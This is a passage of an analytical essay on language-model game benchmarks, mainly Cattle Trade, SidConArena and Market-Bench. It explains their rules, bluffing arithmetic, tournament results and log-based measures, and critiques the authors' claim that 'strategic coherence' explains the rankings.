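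Small cards remain scarce throughout the game because four players start with only sixteen 10s between them and every donkey pays out in a single larger card. An agent that looks only at its total will treat one 100-coin card as equal to ten 10s, which is a mistake whenever it needs to pay a small amount.

### Bidding more than one has

A player may bid more than she can pay, but if she wins, she must show everyone her money and the auction restarts from zero. According to the agents' prompt, a second overbid eliminates the bidder from that auction. Müller and Müller describe the rest of the penalty inconsistently. In their summary of the rules, the overbidder may bid again, up to the amount she has, but according to a comment next to the prompt, she is excluded from the restarted auction.

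Showing the money hurts a player because rivals normally see only how many money cards she holds. Once they know that Ada has 40 coins, anyone who shares an animal with her can offer 50 and be certain to beat any offer she makes. She also can't use zero cards to look rich. Her bidding mistake therefore weakens her in every challenge until her money changes.

A player who keeps count can track everyone's money closely until the first challenge, because everyone starts with 90 coins and auction prices and donkey payouts are public. After a countered challenge, the two players involved learn the amounts offered, but the others learn only who won. The others must then estimate how much money those two have, and an agent has to rely on its notes to do this.

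An overbid can be a deliberate bluff. With 90 coins in hand, Ada might bid 150 for a card that Ben, the auctioneer, badly wants to keep, hoping he will use the buy-right and pay her 150. Ravensburger's rules seem to allow this, because they require a player to show her money when she can't pay what she bid, and she doesn't have to pay anything if the auctioneer buys the card. Müller and Müller treat any bid above an agent's total as a strategic error, so their count of overbids would include such bluffs.

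### Face-down offers

A player can challenge a rival for a type of animal they both own by offering money cards face down. The rival can see how many cards are offered but not their values. He can accept, taking the money and handing over his animal, or counter with a face-down offer of his own. If he counters, the two players swap their money, and whoever offered more takes the other's animal.

The winner of a challenge usually takes one animal card from the loser. If both players hold a pair of that animal, the winner takes the loser's pair. There are only four cards of each animal, so this completes the winner's set and leaves the loser with none of that animal. Nobody can challenge for a completed set.

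Because the players swap offers, the winner pays only the difference. If Ada offers 60 and Ben counters with 50, she wins the animal at a net cost of 10. If she had offered 200, the net cost would have been 150, and Ben would have had that much more for the next challenge. Offering too much in a challenge, like bidding too much in an auction, gives the excess to a competitor.

Each player starts with two zeros, so a player can offer three worthless cards only after receiving another zero in an earlier challenge. Players give away the zeros they bluff with, as they do any other card they offer.

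### When a bluff breaks even

Suppose Ada and Ben each have one sheep, and a sheep is worth 100 coins to both of them. Ada challenges Ben with an offer of zero. If he accepts, she gains a sheep for nothing, which is worth 100. If he counters with 10 coins, she loses her own sheep and receives the 10, a loss of 90. If p is the probability that he accepts, her bluff breaks even when

100p = 90(1 − p), so p = 90/190 ≈ 0.47.

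She should bluff only if she expects Ben to accept more than about 47% of the time.

This calculation assumes that Ada wants the highest average result, that the sheep she might win is worth as much as the one she might lose, and that Ben's counter is always 10. It also ignores what Ben learns about her for later challenges. If Ada also cares about Ben's losses, the answer in this example stays the same. The sheep is worth the same to both of them, so each player's gain equals the other's loss, and both sides of the equation double.

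The calculation also leaves out Ada's option of using her turn to hold an auction, which always brings in either money or a card. If an auction would have been worth 20 coins to her, Ben would have to accept 58% of the time before bluffing became the better choice.

The rest of the game can change the figure much more. If Ben has spent his 10s and his smallest card is a 50, his counter pays Ada 50, and she breaks even at 33%. If instead winning the sheep would complete a set and gain her 500, while losing one would still take away 100, she needs him to accept only 15% of the time. An agent that bluffs in a fixed share of its challenges ignores both its own sets and its rival's money.

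A pure bluff, an offer worth zero, should rarely work against a player who has 10 coins to spare and has thought it through. Suppose Ben can either accept Ada's offer or counter with 10. If her offer is worth zero, countering wins him a sheep worth 100 for 10 coins, a gain of 90, while accepting loses him a sheep worth 100, so countering is 190 coins better. If her offer is worth more than 10, he loses the sheep and collects her money either way, so countering costs him only the extra 10. He should therefore counter whenever he thinks the chance of a zero offer is above 10/200, or 5%.

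The benchmark's rule for ties makes accepting look even worse. Under Ravensburger's rules, the challenger wins a tie at once. In Müller and Müller's version, both players make new offers after a tie, and the challenger wins by default only after three ties. Ben can therefore counter with one of his zero cards, which is all he gives up compared with accepting. If Ada's offer was above zero, he gets her money and loses the sheep, just as if he had accepted. If her offer was also zero, he gets another chance.

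Bluffs work against a rival who has run out of money. If Ben holds only zeros, Ada takes the sheep whether he accepts her zero offer or ties with it three times. The best time to challenge him is therefore just after he has spent everything at an auction and before he can earn more by auctioning a card on his own turn. Ada can help cause this by driving up the price of something he wants. She can also avoid running out herself by dropping out of an auction a little early and keeping a 10 for defence. Dropping out early is integration in the sense used here, because the right bid depends on a challenge that hasn't happened yet.

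### The comparison with earlier benchmarks

Müller and Müller compare their game with six earlier benchmarks. GTBench, AvalonBench, Werewolf and ALYMPICS cover the kinds of test described in the previous section. MACHIAVELLI is a long game in which a single agent faces a scripted world, and Suspicion-Agent tests deception in a game with hidden information. In their table, "binary" scoring means a player wins or loses, and "continuous" scoring means players earn points.

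| Benchmark | Players | Information | Bargaining | Bluffing | Resources to manage | Hidden offers | Money without change | Buy-right | Scoring | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTBench | 2 | Mixed | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Binary | 1–10 |
| AvalonBench | 5–10 | Imperfect | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Binary | 5–10 |
| Werewolf | 5–18 | Imperfect | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Binary | 5–15 |
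| MACHIAVELLI | 1 | Partial | No | No | No | No | No | No | Continuous | 50+ |
| Suspicion-Agent | 3–6 | Imperfect | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Binary | 10–20 |
| ALYMPICS | 5 | Imperfect | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Continuous | 5–10 |
| Cattle Trade | 3–5 | Imperfect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continuous | 50–60 |

Cattle Trade is the only game with a "yes" in every column, but the choice of columns nearly guarantees this, because hidden offers, payments without change and the buy-right are features of this particular card game. A benchmark could require a good deal of bidding, bluffing and saving without any of these features.

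Some of the entries are also debatable. The table marks GTBench as having no bluffing, but Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, list bluffing as an ability needed for three of their ten games (Kuhn Poker, Liar's Dice and a negotiation game). They list bidding for two, and in games such as their blind auction they score the rewards an agent earns, so the scoring isn't always binary. The table lists 5 to 10 turns for ALYMPICS, although its water auction ran for 20 days. Müller and Müller leave out three other collections of games because their properties vary from game to game, but GTBench's do too.

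None of this undermines their main point about GTBench, whose agents play ten separate games. Overpaying in the blind auction doesn't affect a model's position in Liar's Dice, and a successful bluff in Liar's Dice doesn't help it in the other games. In Cattle Trade, overpaying for a horse leaves the buyer with less money to defend her sheep and gives a rival more money to attack them. This kind of connection, which the table has no column for, is the best reason to regard Cattle Trade as a combined game.

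### No talking

The table also has no column for conversation, which Avalon and Werewolf include but Cattle Trade does not. People playing *Kuhhandel* in person can boast about their money, threaten each other or gang up on whoever is ahead, but the agents can't do any of this. Müller and Müller suggest adding chat between the agents in future work.

Players can't talk, so the bargaining is fairly limited. A challenge consists of one offer and one reply, with further rounds only after a tie. Ada can't explain why 60 coins is a fair price for a sheep, offer Ben a goat later if he gives way now, or promise not to challenge him for his cows. Müller and Müller described the game as a test of "negotiation" in an abstract for an earlier workshop version, but the later title uses "bargaining" instead.

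The rules also limit how an agent can deceive. Ada can mislead her rivals a little by bidding for cards she doesn't want, but her main opportunity to deceive them is the face-down offer. This makes bluffs easy to record, since the harness logs the value of every card. However, the game doesn't test how well a model can use conversation to get out of trouble.

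## What happened when language models played Cattle Trade

Müller and Müller ran 242 four-player games of Cattle Trade. In 60 of them, all four players were language models from a pool of six. In another 168, one model from the pool faced three code agents. The other 14 games added a seventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played ten against other models and four against code agents.

The pool contained Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano and three Google models: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All of the models are fairly cheap to run, and Müller and Müller set their reasoning effort to low and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. The results are therefore a poor guide to how stronger models would play, or how these models would play with more reasoning. The prompt contained the rules and an instruction to play optimally, but no advice on strategy.

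Models that wrote more did not reliably play better. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 1,500 tokens each time the harness called it and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only about 80, yet they were the two best models. Haiku wrote the most and came ninth out of ten. Badly formatted replies don't explain the differences in performance either, since they made up less than 1% of every model's output.

### The three programs

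TrackerAgent records every card and payment it can observe and uses them to estimate how much money each rival has left. It bids just above what a rival can afford and uses the buy-right only for a card that completes a set. In challenges, it adjusts its offers to the target's estimated cash.

SetRaceAgent tries to complete sets as quickly as it can. It values a card by how much closer it brings the agent to a set, bids aggressively when a set is nearly complete, and ignores animals it can no longer complete. It prioritizes challenges that advance a set, whatever they cost.

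EconomyAgent tracks payments between players, spends at most a fixed fraction of its wealth per turn, targets rivals who are short of cash and tries not to enrich those who have plenty. It bluffs only when it estimates that the rival is unlikely to counter.

None of the programs learns from experience. They also receive the game state as exact data, while the models have to read it from a written description.

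### Who won

The main ranking covers 98 games: the 70 in which only models played, and 28 in which one model faced one copy of each program. Müller and Müller rated the players with TrueSkill, which estimates a player's strength from the order in which players finish. The ranges in the table extend three standard deviations either side of the estimate, so they should contain the true strength 99.7% of the time if the method's assumptions hold. The last column counts each model's wins in the mixed games, which used seven different combinations of the three programs (only one for Sonnet).

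| Agent | TrueSkill | Games won against three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 ± 3.3 | 19 of 28 |
| TrackerAgent | 28.7 ± 3.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 ± 2.9 | 14 of 28 |
| SetRaceAgent | 27.3 ± 3.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 ± 4.9 | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 ± 2.7 | 3 of 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 ± 2.7 | 4 of 28 |
| EconomyAgent | 22.1 ± 3.5 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 ± 2.8 | 2 of 28 |
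| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 ± 2.9 | 0 of 28 |

Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of its games in the main ranking, where a player of average strength would win about 25%. It completed 3.96 sets per game, compared with an average of 2.5, since four players share ten sets. Haiku and EconomyAgent each completed fewer than 1.7.

TrackerAgent ranks above Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite even though its median score was lower, at 3,550 against 3,930. TrueSkill ratings depend only on finishing order, so a player gains more from winning with 3,000 points than from coming second with 6,000. TrackerAgent won 53.6% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 44.9%, but Gemini often scored well when it came second. Their median scores also aren't really comparable, because all of TrackerAgent's ranked games were against one model and the other two programs, while most of Gemini's were against other models. Their ratings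 differ by only 0.7 points, and another set of games could easily reverse their order.

The ranges of the top five players all overlap, but Gemini 3 Flash's range is entirely above those of DeepSeek and the four players ranked below it. If Müller and Müller used TrueSkill's default settings, Gemini 3 Flash would finish ahead of TrackerAgent in about 59% of games and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in about 94%. Müller and Müller emphasise that TrackerAgent beat six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent beat five. Those counts match the estimated strengths, but they include TrackerAgent's tiny lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and SetRaceAgent's lead over Sonnet, which played only 14 games. The programs' lead over the four weakest models is much clearer.

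The mixed games give a different impression of how models compare with programs. The six models in the pool won 42 of the 168 games, exactly the quarter they would win if models were on average as good as programs. Two models took 33 of those wins, so the main difference is between strong and weak models. Those two are also cheap models run at low reasoning effort, but they seem to have enough of whatever the weak models lack.

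Results also depended on which programs the models played against. Models did worst against two copies of TrackerAgent, and only Gemini 3 Flash won most of those games. Nearly every model did better against two copies of EconomyAgent. But each model played each combination of programs only four times.

### Measuring play from the logs

The harness logs every bid and offer, so Müller and Müller could also compare how the agents played. They report these measures for the same 98 games:

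| Agent | Points per coin | Overbids | Self-bids | Pure bluffs | Buy-right used | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.77 | 0.00% | 21.7% | 8.8% | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| TrackerAgent | 1.55 | 0.00% | 58.7% | 27.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.46 | 0.35% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 32.1% |
| SetRaceAgent | 1.46 | 0.00% | 67.0% | 23.0% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.43% | 4.8% | 15.7% | 22.2% | 44.3% |
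| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.70 | 0.49% | 75.4% | 17.0% | 18.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.74 | 0.47% | 74.6% | 15.2% | 27.6% | 28.6% |
| EconomyAgent | 0.78 | 0.00% | 59.6% | 30.6% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.87% | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.23 | 1.20% | 78.5% | 25.7% | 15.9% | 51.1% |

Points per coin, which Müller and Müller call capital efficiency, is an agent's final score divided by all the coins it paid out in auctions, in challenges and through the buy-right. They calculate it for each game and take the median. Coins received in return are not subtracted, so if Ada offers 60 coins in a challenge and gets Ben's 50 in exchange, all 60 count.

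The overbid rate is the share of auctions in which an agent bid more money than it had. The self-bid rate is the share of an agent's bids that raised its own leading bid. The bluff rate is the share of an agent's challenge offers that consisted entirely of zero cards.

Another measure, bargaining tightness, compares what an agent offered in the challenges it won with what it needed to offer. Only challenges in which the rival countered count. Suppose Ada wins one challenge by offering 60 against 50 and another by offering 200 against 20. Since money comes in steps of 10, offers of 60 and 30 would have been enough. Her tightness is

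(60 + 30)/(60 + 200) ≈ 0.35.

A player who never offered more than necessary when bargaining would score 1. Haiku and GPT-5.4 Nano scored highest, at about 0.4, and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.34. TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent scored only 0.2 to 0.25, although they won far more often than Haiku.

Haiku bargains tightly and seldom bids against itself, yet it finishes near the bottom. This may be because it buys too little, which would be a single weakness rather than a failure to combine separate skills. Its auction bids averaged 31% of the value of the set, the lowest share of any agent. Its tight bargaining could also result from low offers, because the tightness measure leaves out the challenges an agent loses. An agent that always makes low offers wins only against even lower ones, and those narrow wins make it look precise.

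Bluff rates are hard to interpret without knowing who the target was, because a zero offer that is a good bet against one opponent could be a mistake against another. TrackerAgent never accepts a face-down offer, so a bluff against it has little chance of working unless TrackerAgent has run out of money. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted 51.1% of offers, slightly more than the 47% at which a bluff broke even in the sheep example.

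The acceptance rates suggest that most agents defend badly. In the sheep example, a player with 10 coins to spare should counter whenever the chance of a zero offer is above 5%. Every agent bluffed more often than that, but the models still accepted between 26% and 51% of offers. TrackerAgent never accepted, which looks sensible by comparison. But Haiku accepted fewer offers than any other model and didn't win, so good defence isn't enough.

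### Overbids, self-bids and empty challenges

Müller and Müller identify three failures in the weaker models: bidding more than they have, bidding against themselves, and starting challenges without any money.

Overbidding seems the simplest of the three mistakes to avoid, because the harness prints the current price and the agent's total money in the same prompt, and the agent only has to compare them. It was also rare. An agent auctions roughly ten of the 40 cards itself, so it can bid in about 30 auctions per game. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite overbid most often, and its rate works out to about one overbid every three games. An agent loses no coins directly by overbidding, so this mistake alone probably didn't put the model in last place.

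Self-bidding was much more common. In one game, DeepSeek was the only bidder for a card and raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds. The average player has only slightly more than 850 coins at the end of the game, and if the auctioneer sells, the full bid goes to a rival.

DeepSeek would have lost nothing by passing, because a leader who passes keeps the lead and can still respond if someone else bids. But the prompt doesn't include this information, and it gives all bidders, including the leader, the instruction "To win, bid HIGHER than current price." It also identifies the leader only by number, such as "Current winner: Player 3", so an agent has to keep track of its own number. A model that follows the instruction literally, or overlooks its own number, will keep raising its own bid even if it can reason correctly about auctions.

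The buy-right can also give a leader a good reason to raise her own bid. If Ada leads with 60 coins for the horse that is worth 200 to Ben, raising her bid to 110 will make him sell it to her instead of keeping it. This might justify one jump to a higher price but not 49 small raises, because Ben decides only after the bidding ends.

Müller and Müller acknowledge that they can't tell a confused self-bid from a deliberate one, but in their discussion they still list self-bidding among the failures that "never surface in code agents". In fact, the three code agents made between 59% and 67% of their bids against themselves, and two of them were among the four best players. Self-bidding therefore doesn't reliably indicate bad play, except perhaps in extreme cases like DeepSeek's.

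Challenges without money look more like a failure to combine skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly spent its money in auctions and then challenged rivals with nothing to offer. In one game, it challenged a rival for a goose when it had no money, so a counteroffer of 10 coins would have beaten it. If cards remained in the deck, it could have held an auction instead. Its earlier spending should have affected its next move, but apparently didn't. If the deck had run out, though, it may have had no alternative to a challenge. Offering zero is also the right choice against a rival who has no money.

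Gemini 3 Flash distinguished between these situations. According to Müller and Müller, it offered zero to bankrupt rivals and 500 coins or more to rich ones when they were competing for a valuable animal. In one game, it completed its fourth set by paying far more than the set was worth on its own, and gained about 1,800 points because of the multiplication in the scoring. The model was integrating skills, since what it would pay depended on its other sets and what it offered depended on its rival's money. But the evidence consists of a few selected games, and Müller and Müller don't report how often the model made the opposite choice.

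### Does coherence explain the ranking?

Müller and Müller conclude that an agent's rank is more strongly associated with "strategic coherence" than with any single skill. By coherence they mean spending efficiently, staying within one's means and adapting bids to the phase of the game. They don't support the comparison with a regression or a correlation.

Efficiency follows the ranking closely, as expected, because both depend on an agent's score. The score decides where the agent finishes, its finishing positions determine its TrueSkill rating, and efficiency is the score divided by the coins it has paid out. Suppose Ada has horses and cows, for 3,600 points, and has paid out 2,000 coins. Her efficiency is 1.8. If she completes the chickens for another 50 coins, her score rises to 5,430 and her efficiency to 2.65. If nobody else bids for the last chicken and she gets it for free, her efficiency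 rises to 2.72. These increases don't depend on whether she spent her first 2,000 coins wisely.

More generally, let S be an agent's score in a game and C the coins it paid out. Taking logarithms, and leaving out games with a score of zero,

log(S/C) = log S − log C,

so the covariance between log S and log efficiency is

Var(log S) − Cov(log S, log C).

This is positive unless spending rises at least in proportion to the score. If a player with twice the score typically spends less than twice as much, successful agents will look efficient even if they are no more careful with money.

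*Ratios* (2007) describes a related problem using storks and babies. If we divide both the number of babies and the number of storks by the number of women, the two rates can be strongly correlated even though storks have no effect on births. Both rates share the number of women, just as both sides of the comparison in Cattle Trade share the score.

Some of the other measures are less closely related to the result. Their rank correlations with TrueSkill, calculated from the published figures, are below. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

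| Measure | Seven models | All ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| More points per coin | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Fewer overbids | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Fewer pure bluffs | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| More use of the buy-right | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Fewer self-bids | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Lower bids relative to set value | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Fewer offers accepted | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Among the models, avoiding overbids predicts rank exactly as well as efficiency does. Müller and Müller count avoiding overbids as part of coherence, under "resource discipline", but comparing a bid with the money in one's hand does not seem to require combining several skills. Their own figures contradict their claim if this is a single skill, and if it counts as coherence instead, an agent can show coherence by getting one simple comparison right.

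The results also don't show that avoiding overbids is the key to the game. EconomyAgent never overbids and still came eighth. The middle of that order depends on very few mistakes. With about 30 auctions per game, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano each overbid roughly seven times and Sonnet about twice. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the data can't establish that bluffing or the buy-right matters less than efficiency.

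The evidence that the models adapt to the phase of the game is weaker. Müller and Müller measure each bid as a fraction of the set's value, and Gemini 3 Flash's average rose nearly tenfold, from 0.26 early in the game to 2.49 late in it. But the money supply grows by slightly more, from 90 coins per player to 940, so an agent that always bid the same share of its money would show much the same pattern without adapting its strategy. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the second-best model, increased its bids only threefold, to 0.65. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano, which performed much worse, ended at 1.65 and 2.09, close to SetRaceAgent's 1.55 and TrackerAgent's 1.92.

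Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed at about 2.1 throughout, which Müller and Müller interpret as a failure to adapt. But the measure gives a lot of weight to cheap animals. A bid of 100 coins for a chicken counts as 10, while a bid of 1,000 for a horse counts as 1. Players start with 90 coins, so at first they can afford to bid twice a set's value only for a chicken or a goose. The model's early average therefore mostly reflects its bids for these two cheapest animals, and paying a lot for them can be reasonable for a player who expects to collect other sets.

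The programs' rankings are the biggest problem for the coherence claim. EconomyAgent's rules look the most like integration, since its spending and bluffing depend on its rivals' money and on whom a payment would help, but it came eighth. SetRaceAgent, whose rules pursue challenges regardless of cost, came fourth. Müller and Müller conclude from the rankings that using information and acquiring cards decisively matter more than caution, not that coherence matters most. EconomyAgent may have done badly only because its spending limit was too low, and it might play well with a higher one. Three programs that differ in so many ways can't settle whether linking decisions together is what wins, but their results don't support that idea.

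Müller and Müller gave a different explanation for success in a workshop paper on a smaller version of the study, with six models and 33 games. They found that "strategic commitment", measured by the size of challenge offers and the use of the buy-right, strongly predicted success, while pure bluffing did badly. In the larger study, use of the buy-right still predicts success about as well as avoiding overbids does across all ten agents. But it separates the best models less neatly, because GPT-5.4 Nano used the buy-right more than Gemini 3 Flash did. TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent also did well while bluffing more than most of the models.

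With so many possible measures and so few agents, some measure will probably match the ranking by luck. A more convincing test would use a measure chosen before the games begin and based on decisions rather than results, such as whether an agent bids more for the same card when it already holds other sets. Müller and Müller suggest running frontier models with full reasoning budgets next, which would provide new games for such a test.

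## Games with open trading, production and bankruptcy

In Cattle Trade, the skills depend on each other because agents use the same money for all of them. Two other benchmarks link skills differently. In SidConArena, agents trade for the materials they need for production, so a bad deal can leave a machine idle. In Market-Bench, agents run competing shops that must buy stock before they can sell it, and a shop is out of the game if its funds fall below zero.

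### One turn of SidConArena

SidConArena is a computer version of *Sidereal Confluence*, a board game about trade between species with different economies. Each player owns converters, which turn some goods into others. One converter turns three units of Energy into one unit of Hypertech.

A turn has three phases. In the first, the agents negotiate. They post messages on a shared board about what they want and can offer, and send each other proposals in ordinary language. The messages are not binding, but a trade is once both sides confirm it. The software then checks that they own the goods and swaps them immediately.

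In the second phase, each agent decides which converters to run. In the third, the agents submit secret bids for colonies and technologies, which they keep for later turns. They pay in a good called Ships, and higher bidders choose first from the items on offer.

Because production comes after trading, an agent can't trade this turn's output until the next turn. If it needs more Ships for the coming auction, it has to buy them with goods its converters may need. A player's score is the value of everything it holds after the last turn, so a colony is worth buying only if enough turns remain for it to produce at least as much value as the agent bid. A rough estimate of a colony's worth is its output per turn times the number of turns left.

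### When a fair trade is a bad one

Suppose Ada has three units of Industry and two Ships, each with a listed value of 1. She also has a converter that turns three Industry into goods worth 5. Ben offers her one Ship for one Industry.

According to the list, this trade is exactly fair, but it leaves Ada with two Industry, too few to run her converter. If she refuses, she ends the production phase with goods worth 5 and two Ships, for a total of 7. If she accepts, she ends it with two Industry and three Ships, for a total of 5, which is 2 less than if she had refused.

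Now suppose the auction includes a colony that will produce goods worth 2 on every later turn, and Ada needs three Ships to win it. If T turns remain, the colony will bring in about 2T. By trading with Ben and winning the colony, she ends up with her two Industry plus 2T. Trading is therefore better than refusing when

2 + 2T > 7,

which means that at least three turns must remain. With six turns left, she gets 14 instead of 7. With one turn left, she gets only 4 if she buys the colony, so she should refuse the trade and run her converter.

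The same trade can therefore be a good move early in the game and a mistake late in it. An agent that compares only listed values will consider it fair both times. Ada needs to know what her converter can make and what the auction will cost before she can judge Ben's offer.

### Self-play and the tournament

The designers tested SidConArena with models ranging from GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In self-play, copies of one model filled every seat. In a 20-game tournament, different models played in the same game, and the designers calculated Elo ratings of their relative strength from the final scores. The stronger models generally did better in both formats.

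Self-play shows how well a group of identical agents runs an economy, but it shows little about whether each of them bargains well. If one agent gives up three Industry for one Ship, another copy of the same model gains whatever the first one loses, so the model's average score changes only if the trade affects what the agents can produce. In a mixed game, a bad trade helps a rival and can lower the model's rating.

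The results are equally consistent with stronger models being better at combining skills and with their being better at each skill, because a model that reads converter rules more accurately would also finish with more. The designers also caution that auctions, unequal starting positions and the course of a negotiation can affect individual games.

### Overpriced Ships and hasty sales

The designers looked through the records of self-play games to explain what went wrong. They found agents that mispriced goods, bargained passively and invested too late. Their examples come from selected games and don't show how often these failures happened.

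The mispricing mostly involved Ships. In one game, GPT-4o-mini gave DeepSeek V3.2 three Industry, with a combined listed value of 3, for one Ship worth 1, and called the deal highly favourable. Claude Opus 4 advertised an offer of two Food for one Ship as fair, although the Food was worth twice as much. The designers suggest that the models associate ships with something rare and important, and confuse a Ship's usefulness in auctions with its price in a trade.

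But a Ship's usefulness in an auction is a good reason to give more for it. In the example above, suppose Ben had demanded all three of Ada's Industry for the third Ship. Accepting would leave her with no Industry and an idle converter, but with at least four turns remaining, the colony would bring in 8 or more, compared with 7 if she refused. She would be right to give three times the listed value. We can't tell whether GPT-4o-mini made a mistake without knowing what it did with the Ship.

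Two other examples are even less clear. DeepSeek V3.2 sold Claude Opus 4 a Ship for two Culture, which had a listed value of 2. The designers count this against DeepSeek because it could have used the Ship for bidding, but by their own price list it made a profit. Qwen-Plus asked for four Culture and one Biotech, worth 5.5 in total, for one Ship. That price is extreme, but it was only a request. Opening with an ambitious price is also a standard bargaining tactic, and the designers elsewhere criticise the agents for using it too little.

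The example of passive bargaining is more persuasive. An agent held a scarce unit of Hypertech that several others wanted. It accepted the first offer as reasonable, without making a counteroffer or asking the other buyers what they would pay. It might have lost the first buyer by waiting, but asking for a better price is usually low-risk when someone else is interested. This could be a weakness in bargaining alone, since the agent didn't need to consider production or auctions to notice a second buyer.

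The late investments look more like a failure to connect decisions. On each turn, an agent conserved its resources and avoided moves it didn't have the resources for, which seemed sensible. But it didn't buy productive assets early enough to recover their value, and it ended the game with little capacity to turn its goods into points. If Ada exchanged three Ships for a colony with six turns left, the colony would return goods worth 12, but with one turn left it would return only 2, less than the Ships were worth.

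Even here, the failure may come partly from the harness, which makes separate calls to the model for planning, trading, production, bidding and choosing an asset. At the start of each turn, one call produces a plan from the current state of the game, and later calls receive that plan as context. If the plan leaves out next turn's auction, the trading call may sell the Ships the agent needs for it. The model would then have failed to plan or to pass on information, but it might still be able to combine the decisions if it saw them all at once.

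### Running a shop in Market-Bench

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 models into one market as competing shops. Each shop starts with $22,500. In each of the game's six rounds, the shops buy stock from a supplier and then sell it to the public.

The supplier offers 1,000 units of eight items, with minimum prices from 50 to 2,000 dollars. Each shop submits sealed bids stating how many units it wants and how much it will pay per unit. The supplier serves the highest bidders first and charges them what they bid. Shops bid in two rounds, so they can revise their bids before the supplier allocates the stock.

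A shop's bids can't add up to more than its funds. If they do, the simulator rejects them, and the shop gets nothing. This makes addition surprisingly important. In a sample bid that Zheng and colleagues attribute to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model asks for 110 units each of two items at 51 dollars and 75 units of a third at 151. The total is

110 × 51 + 110 × 51 + 75 × 151 = 22,545,

which is 45 dollars too much. A shop that repeated this bid in the second round would have nothing to sell. (The harness does inform agents when they have overspent, so they have a chance to correct the mistake.)

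Each shop then sets its prices and writes a slogan of up to 25 words. The 200 simulated buyers fall into four groups. Thrifty buyers care little about slogans, while others respond to words about ethics, exclusivity or quality. The shops don't know which buyers want what and have to infer it from past sales.

A buyer doesn't see every shop. The simulator turns each slogan and each buyer's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the two lists are. A shop's weight in the draw for a buyer's attention is

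w = exp(λs),

where s is the similarity and λ is the buyer's sensitivity to slogans, from 0.2 for thrifty buyers to 0.9 for those who want exclusive goods. The simulator draws 12 of the 20 shops according to these weights. The buyer then goes to the cheapest of the 12 that has the item in stock.

Slogans hardly matter in practice, although in principle a shop needs to bid, price and advertise well, and failure at any one of these can ruin the others. The models' average similarity scores ranged only from 0.639 to 0.691. Even for the buyers most sensitive to slogans, a shop with the best average gets exp(0.9 × 0.052) ≈ 1.05 times the weight of one with the worst, which would raise its chance of being seen from 60% to about 62%. Slogans could matter more if the models wrote very different ones, but the models quickly converged on similar messages.

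Zheng and colleagues interpret this convergence as a failure to find a distinctive market position. But copying a safe slogan seems reasonable when there is so little to gain from a better one.

### Who made money

The main score is profit, averaged over ten runs of the market. These results cover 11 of the 20 models. Bid efficiency is the share of requested units that a shop won, reduced in proportion to how far it paid above the minimum price. The fill rate is the share of demand directed at a shop that the shop could satisfy.

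| Model | Profit (dollars) | Profit margin | Bid efficiency | Fill rate | Slogan match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36,589 | 16.7% | 0.792 | 22.1% | 0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,104 | 19.0% | 0.795 | 19.4% | 0.675 |
| o3 | 13,368 | 9.7% | 0.699 | 41.8% | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,619 | 15.8% | 0.411 | 9.7% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o | 7,619 | 11.7% | 0.450 | 7.9% | 0.669 |
| Phi-4 | 7,565 | 11.0% | 0.386 | 9.1% | 0.677 |
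| Llama 3.1 70B | 2,444 | 6.8% | 0.195 | 3.5% | 0.673 |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 1,360 | 3.7% | 0.418 | 5.0% | 0.685 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 616 | 7.2% | 0.237 | 1.3% | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.677 |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | −58 | −0.4% | 0.216 | 1.5% | 0.659 |

The two Gemini models made just over half of the total profit, and 14 of the 20 models made less than 3,500 dollars. Larger models didn't always make more. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, made more than five times as much as ERNIE 4.5 300B. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best current ones.

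Profit had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the fill rate, 0.68 with bid efficiency and only 0.16 with the slogan score. The high correlation with the fill rate is partly expected, because both profit and the fill rate depend on the number of units sold. Bid efficiency is more informative because it measures what happened before the shop opened. A shop that loses the auction has nothing to sell, whatever its price or slogan.

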